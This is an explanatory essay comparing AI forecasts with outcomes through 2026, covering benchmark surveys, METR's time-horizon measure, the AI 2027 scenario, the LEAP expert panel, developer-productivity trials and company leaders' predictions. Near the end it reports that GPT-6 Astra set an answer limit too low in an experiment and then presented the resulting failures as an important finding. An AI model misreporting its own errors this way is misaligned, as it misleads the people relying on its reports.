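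A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 30. In 2021 and 2022 forecasters had greatly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, but this time their forecasts were too low on some benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on two.

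The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median forecast was much too low before o3 came out and somewhat too high afterwards. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was about 19%. Epoch AI's analyst had expected well over 50% by the end of the year, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He thinks he reacted too strongly to o3.

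Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Only a few dozen explained their answers, but two mistakes stand out. Some forecasters thought the tasks sounded hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions may attract regulators' attention, but developers did publish them.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The forecasters reasonably argued that developers were working hard on this benchmark, that reasoning models suited it, and that scores on the steep part of an S-shaped curve usually keep rising quickly. Epoch AI could not fully explain why progress fell short. Faulty questions probably affect only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many.

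Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Their accuracy was about the same as everyone else's, so a year of results did little to settle who was right about 2030. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the most important abilities can also expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away.

### Risk ratings and biology

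OpenAI rated its models' potential for harm in four areas, from low to critical. Survey respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April, so that question could not be resolved.

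The average Brier score of those three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to tell much about the forecasters' skill. OpenAI also sets the ratings itself, so forecasters had to predict the company's judgement as well as its models' abilities.

Forecasters were most clearly wrong about the weapons rating. To be rated "high", a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known one. Many forecasters correctly doubted that models would invent new threats, but they also doubted that models would help beginners much. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 had probably met the second condition.

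In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI system would match a leading team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most experts thought this would happen after 2030, but when researchers ran the comparison, they found that o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. The 2022 survey's respondents had similarly underestimated what existing models could do in simple programming.

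### Revenue and public concern

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated it by almost half.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the real total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

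Some forecasters may also have confused annualised revenue with total sales for the year, which would be lower for a growing company. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found only two that clearly made this mistake. Nine used the right measure, and the others were too vague to tell.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. A few had predicted more than 5%, because they expected job losses and fears about safety to attract much more attention than they did.

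### Were the ranges wide enough?

About a third of the forecasters on each numerical question also gave an 80% interval.

| Question | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The average is about 77%, close to the intended 80%, but the intervals were a little too wide on three benchmarks and much too narrow on revenue. With only seven questions, one unexpected boom in sales can make a large share of the group look overconfident.

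Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, found much stronger signs of overconfidence before any answers were known. In late 2024 he asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and requested 90% intervals. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer fell inside more than half of the readers' intervals (Carlini, 2025), so at least half of the intervals must turn out wrong, compared with about a tenth if the readers were well calibrated.

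The same problem appeared across Carlini's questions. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, a very narrow range for a company in a fast-changing industry. On the programming question, others gave upper limits that existing models had probably already passed. Carlini suspected that these readers had last tried a chatbot in early 2023.

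Carlini's readers had the harder task of forecasting two to five years ahead instead of one. AI Digest's intervals were also optional, and people who choose to give an interval may think more carefully about uncertainty than people who have to.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

Benchmark percentages are hard to compare and stop being informative once systems approach the maximum. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed another measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR rated each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

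"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" used about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from its name. A task in the middle of the range was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, which took 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster took eight hours.

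Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks while being timed, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

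probability of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's time horizon, *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is the standard S-shaped function. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1 (using natural logarithms), the system has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

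The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to the horizon doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

### One doubling calculation

The best model in METR's first results was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, then *m* months later it should be:

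59 minutes × 2^(*m*/7)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, in November. The formula predicts a horizon of 2 hours 24 minutes. METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, twice as long.

Progress appears to have outrun this forecast too, but the measurement was very uncertain. METR (2026) gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the prediction. One of the method's designers wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

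The same arithmetic can be carried further, to a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this length partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of work is about 31 times longer, or almost five doublings. The date then depends on which years the forecaster uses to measure the trend:

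| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Kwa and colleagues originally gave mid-2029 as their central estimate. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, two factors that calculations like this leave out.

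### Objections to the trend

METR's original set has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' published results rose from one hour to four during 2025, a range covered by just 14 tasks. It argues that 14 tasks are too few to support large conclusions about the future of AI, or even about which model is better. METR later doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

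METR's new set of tasks also changed its estimates for models it had already tested. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 without any new model coming out.

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. METR (2026) took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model with a horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimate fell to 9 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushed its halfway point further out. METR also found a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

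A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the horizon for 80% success may be only about a quarter as long. It also notes that human time can't explain every gain in AI ability, because some puzzles that people solve in moments are hard for machines, and some tasks that take people a long time are quick for machines. In METR's follow-up work, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require looking at a screen than on software tasks.

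In a small test on METR's own software, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it, and the AI systems' success tracked the contractors' times more closely than the staff's. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a capable newcomer, which an experienced colleague might finish in 20 minutes.

These objections cast more doubt on any one model's horizon than on the long-run trend. If the tasks are unusually easy for machines, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth may hardly change. The horizons in the original paper also span a factor of several thousand, so an error of a factor of two or three in one of them barely changes the trend line. The objection about long tasks is more serious for forecasts, because it affects the most recent measurements and could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.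 By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's existing tasks.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, used time horizons more ambitiously. It describes a fictional company that automates programming, then AI research, and builds systems far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project included many numbers so that it could later check how closely events were following the story.

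AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario using a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that a measure is moving as fast as predicted. If something was predicted to take six months and takes a year, the multiplier is 0.5.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
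| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the numerical measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project, which was grading its own predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the project averaged the results within each category before combining them. Counting every prediction equally would have given a more flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

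Dividing the scenario's timings by the multiplier, 0.65, gives a new forecast. The scenario's last stage, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November 2026 the group again expected it to begin in 2027.

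Progress on SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest of the measures. In the scenario, the best score rose 13 points by the middle of 2025, from 72% to 85%. The actual rise was 2.5 points. AI Digest's forecasters were also too high on this benchmark, which suggests that many people shared the reasons for expecting quick progress. The scenario's revenue forecast was slightly too low, while theirs was far too low.

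Many of the written predictions also held up. As predicted, personal assistants that could order food or book travel struggled to find users in 2025, while programming agents began to change how software developers worked. Some of the other statements were easy to get right because they described things that were already true in April 2025.

The model behind the scenario's dates attracted more criticism, including a long critique of its methods by the pseudonymous writer titotal, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, checked the critique for factual errors and agreed with some of it, but not with its wider argument. Correcting the main error pushed the model's median date for a superhuman programmer back by about nine months. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

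A graph published with the scenario was also wrong, because it showed the 80% time horizon rising faster than it did in the model's own central path for a 2027 breakthrough. By early 2026, METR's measurements were rising at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph but 1.04 times the pace of the model's path. Progress was therefore either about a third slower than forecast or almost exactly on pace, depending on which path was used for comparison. Readers who had seen only the graph could reasonably feel misled by the 1.04 figure, even if it is the better test of the model.

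AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project later said that grading this forecast as behind was arguably too harsh. AI had become more useful to researchers during 2025, but the project had overestimated how useful it was at the start of the year. It lowered that estimate after METR tested programmers directly.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

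For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models.

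Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them more for accurate predictions. These figures show what each group's answer means for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| Source | Change in time | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
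| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

Everyone expected AI to save the developers time, but it slowed them down. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but all the forecasts were well outside that range. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after months of using it.

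Screen recordings gave some clues to the cause. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them better than any model did. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the projects and their overoptimism about AI.

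The result does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. Earlier experiments had found large time savings on small, self-contained exercises, and someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code may well have benefited in early 2025. The developers' mistaken impressions matter more widely, because many claims about AI's effect on productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much time it saves them.

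METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out no effect.

These estimates are probably too low, because the most enthusiastic users avoided the experiment. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and a growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks AI was probably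 saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but it says its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

The experts' forecast of a 38% saving was badly wrong for the trial they were asked about, but a saving of that size is at the edge of the second experiment's interval for returning developers. The experts may have been about a year early. The second experiment can't show whether they were, because it lost many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest savings.

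### Company leaders' deadlines

In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading, this was wrong. In late 2025, one of the strongest public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a person five hours, and models were much worse at tasks that depended on sight.

Other predictions were too vague to score. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Programming agents did spread quickly, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, but Altman hadn't said how large a change would count as material. Mark Zuckerberg also said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year capable of working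 as a mid-level engineer, a standard that varies by employer. Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the main part of a requested change but left out tests or documentation that the project required.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. For the world's code as a whole, the 90% forecast, which was due by September 2025 at the latest, was far too early. In February 2026 METR put Claude Code's share of changes on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, at about 4%. Other AI tools also wrote code, and people often submit AI-written code under their own names, but these are very unlikely to have brought the total anywhere near 90%.

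The forecast was much closer to correct at Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% part had already come true there and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with. The clearest company-wide figure came a year later, when Infobae reported that Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That was a year after the deadline, but the figure doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. The second half of the forecast, that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, had still not clearly come true at Anthropic six months after that date.

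Even a 90% share doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who led METR's work on time horizons, tried to estimate the resulting gain in research output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and in every economic model he tried, programming agents alone more than doubled output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

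## Forecasts for 2026 and how they are turning out

By early December 2026, AI had passed several levels that forecasters had not expected it to reach until the end of the year, or even until 2030. The largest surprises came in mathematics. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by then were right. Many of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned since June 2025.

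### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is due to run until 2028. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to represent the American population. Participants explain their numerical forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds of questions, called waves.

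LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so unlike most of the AI Impacts surveys, it can show whether individuals change their minds. It also includes questions about the next year or two, so some of the forecasters' answers can soon be checked against what happened.

The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts in the first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

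Nine months of rapid progress changed the panel's long-run views only a little. In the first and eighth waves, LEAP participants rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved.

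The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

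The 2050 date assumes that the system arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, their answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). They gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which becomes 60% without it. A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 puts the overall 50% date at about 2057.

### A vote share reported as a probability

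The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported one of LEAP's first results in a misleading way, saying that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had read three scenarios for that year, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer.

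LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that 23 in every 100 panellists would pick the rapid scenario would answer 23%. An expert who saw a 23% chance that all of them would pick it and a 77% chance that none would might give the same answer. The answers therefore don't show how likely anyone thought the scenario was. Panellists would also be choosing the closest of only three descriptions, so the one they pick may still match reality poorly.

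A reader pointed out both problems in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its summary. The critic titotal published a full explanation of the error. The later question about artificial general intelligence also depends on what panellists will think, but it asks directly for a probability.

Good Judgment made a separate complaint about the fifth wave, which asked when AI would overtake superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post left out important qualifications that were in the full report. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in that question, but both disputes are a reason to check the wording of a LEAP question before quoting the answer.

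### Four forecasts against results

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the fullest comparison so far of forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, scored the forecasts of the panel's groups, company leaders and himself. The table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming-contest problems, and the forecasts are for its hardest category.

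| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Already reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

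Todd expected AI systems to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. His forecast was higher than most, but AI systems were already ahead of it by the end of 2025, when the best score was about 40%. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public thought AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems.

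Published results for LiveCodeBench Pro differ. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems. Solving eight would give 53%, so three more correct answers, from another model or another attempt, could account for the whole difference. The site also changes its problems every quarter, so the two figures may refer to different sets.

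With only 15 problems, the exact percentage means little. The 95% confidence interval for five correct answers runs from about 15% to 58%, which includes both figures. When LEAP asked the question in late 2025, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore meant that they expected the best model to solve about one more problem within a year. By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, the experts' median forecast for 2030.

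The time-horizon forecasts were out of date before the wave closed. When the wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any measured system completed 80% of the time would take a skilled person 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which doubled the figure to just over three hours. Panellists were therefore forecasting an end-of-year level that an existing model had probably already reached. The same thing had happened with GPT-4's score on MMLU in 2023.

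The panel's forecasts were also low compared with the recent trend. If the 80% horizon grows at the rates METR measured for 50% success, it will rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.7 hours by the end of December on the trend since 2019, or to about 11 hours on the trend since 2024. The experts' and superforecasters' medians are close to the slower trend. Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to the 5.8 hours implied by the trend since 2023, and in October he thought it was on track.

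AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue more than any other target for 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic then more than tripled theirs in about seven months. Todd may have overcorrected for the 2025 underestimate with his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026. He now thinks that figure may be too high, though the result could still fall within his range.

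Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, 71% more. Todd estimates that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, compared with about 65% in the AI Futures Project's own grading for 2025. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

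That is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought extreme. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. Events that run a little behind the scenario may therefore be close to what they expected.

Three of the AI Futures Project's staff also did well in the survey of forecasts for 2025, coming 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They gained most on cybersecurity, which advanced faster than respondents overall expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly. These rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because staff could choose whether to show their names beside their forecasts. The organisers repeated the survey in January 2026, with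 questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, and can score it after the year ends.

### Who was furthest off

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the past 18 months the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests a rule of thumb that something a leader predicts will happen in six months will take six to 18 months.

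This ranking matches the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to AI's rapid gains on tests, but it may not hold for current forecasts. In LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public's median forecast was 2037. Superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's importance about twice as much as experts did, perhaps because they noticed that their earlier forecasts had been too low.

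Todd checked the forecasts in October 2026, before the year was over, which made underestimates easier to find than overestimates. He could already tell that a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low, because the best score never falls, but nobody can show that a forecast for the end of December is too high until then. Some of the forecasts that look safe now may turn out to have been too high, as his own revenue figure might. The timing doesn't explain the largest misses, though, since a system had already scored 94% on FrontierMath in September.

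Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or return to the earlier one, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged gains in benchmark scores by counting percentage points. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems a system can solve.

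Forecasts of FrontierMath scores can depend heavily on the starting score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score before o3, in late 2024, as 2%. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%. A straight line through these scores reaches about 70% by September 2026. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each month, reaches about 91%, close to the actual 94%. But if the curve starts from o3's 24%, announced a few weeks after the 2% score, it reaches only 55%, so a forecaster who chose the right kind of curve could still have been far too low.

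Todd made his later forecasts after correcting for both mistakes, and he says they have been more accurate. Of the five formal forecasts he scored, three were inside his ranges and two were much too slow. He also reviewed his March 2025 article, which argued that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. Critics at the time accused him of believing the companies' hype. About three of the article's projections for the end of 2026 were on track, and three or four were too slow.

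AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September and marked only one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Elon Musk on AI smarter than any person, Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less reliable than average, and five is a very small sample. It also marked Altman's prediction as a miss even though he had not said how large a change would count.

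Amodei's prediction about code fits Todd's rule at Anthropic, where AI's share of the code passed 90% within 18 months, but not in software as a whole.

The leaders' boldest forecasts are not yet due. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than such predictions. Staff at these companies seem to share their leaders' expectations. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mostly on how fast it would improve.

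### Mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. AI seems to have solved a second in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November AI proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

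The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by itself shows that the researchers' estimate was about 28 years too late. It is hard to dispute that this achievement counts, unlike most of the milestones in these surveys.

Researchers' forecasts had not been getting more accurate, either. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents to the 2023 survey expected such a solution in 27 years, around 2050. A year later, after the first reasoning models had appeared, the forecast had moved slightly later. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal.

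LEAP's experts came closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%. The event has now happened, so the 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if the chance was spread evenly over the years to 2040, it implied only about a 7% chance by November 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

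Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that as late as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd says his forecast missed because he did not expect AI to saturate FrontierMath so soon, and because he thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and discovering something new. The gap turned out to be small. At the end of 2025, the best system solved two-fifths of FrontierMath's problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

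Mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The rise in actual use could be larger or smaller, since some people who use AI don't mention it and attitudes to admitting it may have changed.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answers, which gives developers a clear training signal. Progress in other fields has been less dramatic. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the model set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A forecaster who raised every estimate to match the surprise in mathematics could easily overestimate progress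 elsewhere.

### Small economic effects

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on output or jobs by 2026, and so far it has not had them. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". LEAP's median expert still expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, though more slowly than the 6.8% implied by the past trend. Amodei, however, warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so his forecast remains open.

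Economies usually change little over a year or two, so predicting this takes no special insight into AI. Still, the forecasters were right where several company leaders had predicted much more dramatic change. They also didn't assume that rapid gains on tests would immediately transform the economy. Many underestimated how widely people would use AI at work. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

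Epoch AI has tested one explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the exercise in *We tried to automate Epoch* to tasks that Epoch staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to a colleague. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks.

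The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which was not enough for Epoch AI to accept any of the work without changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. When asked for a chart and given many examples of the house style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

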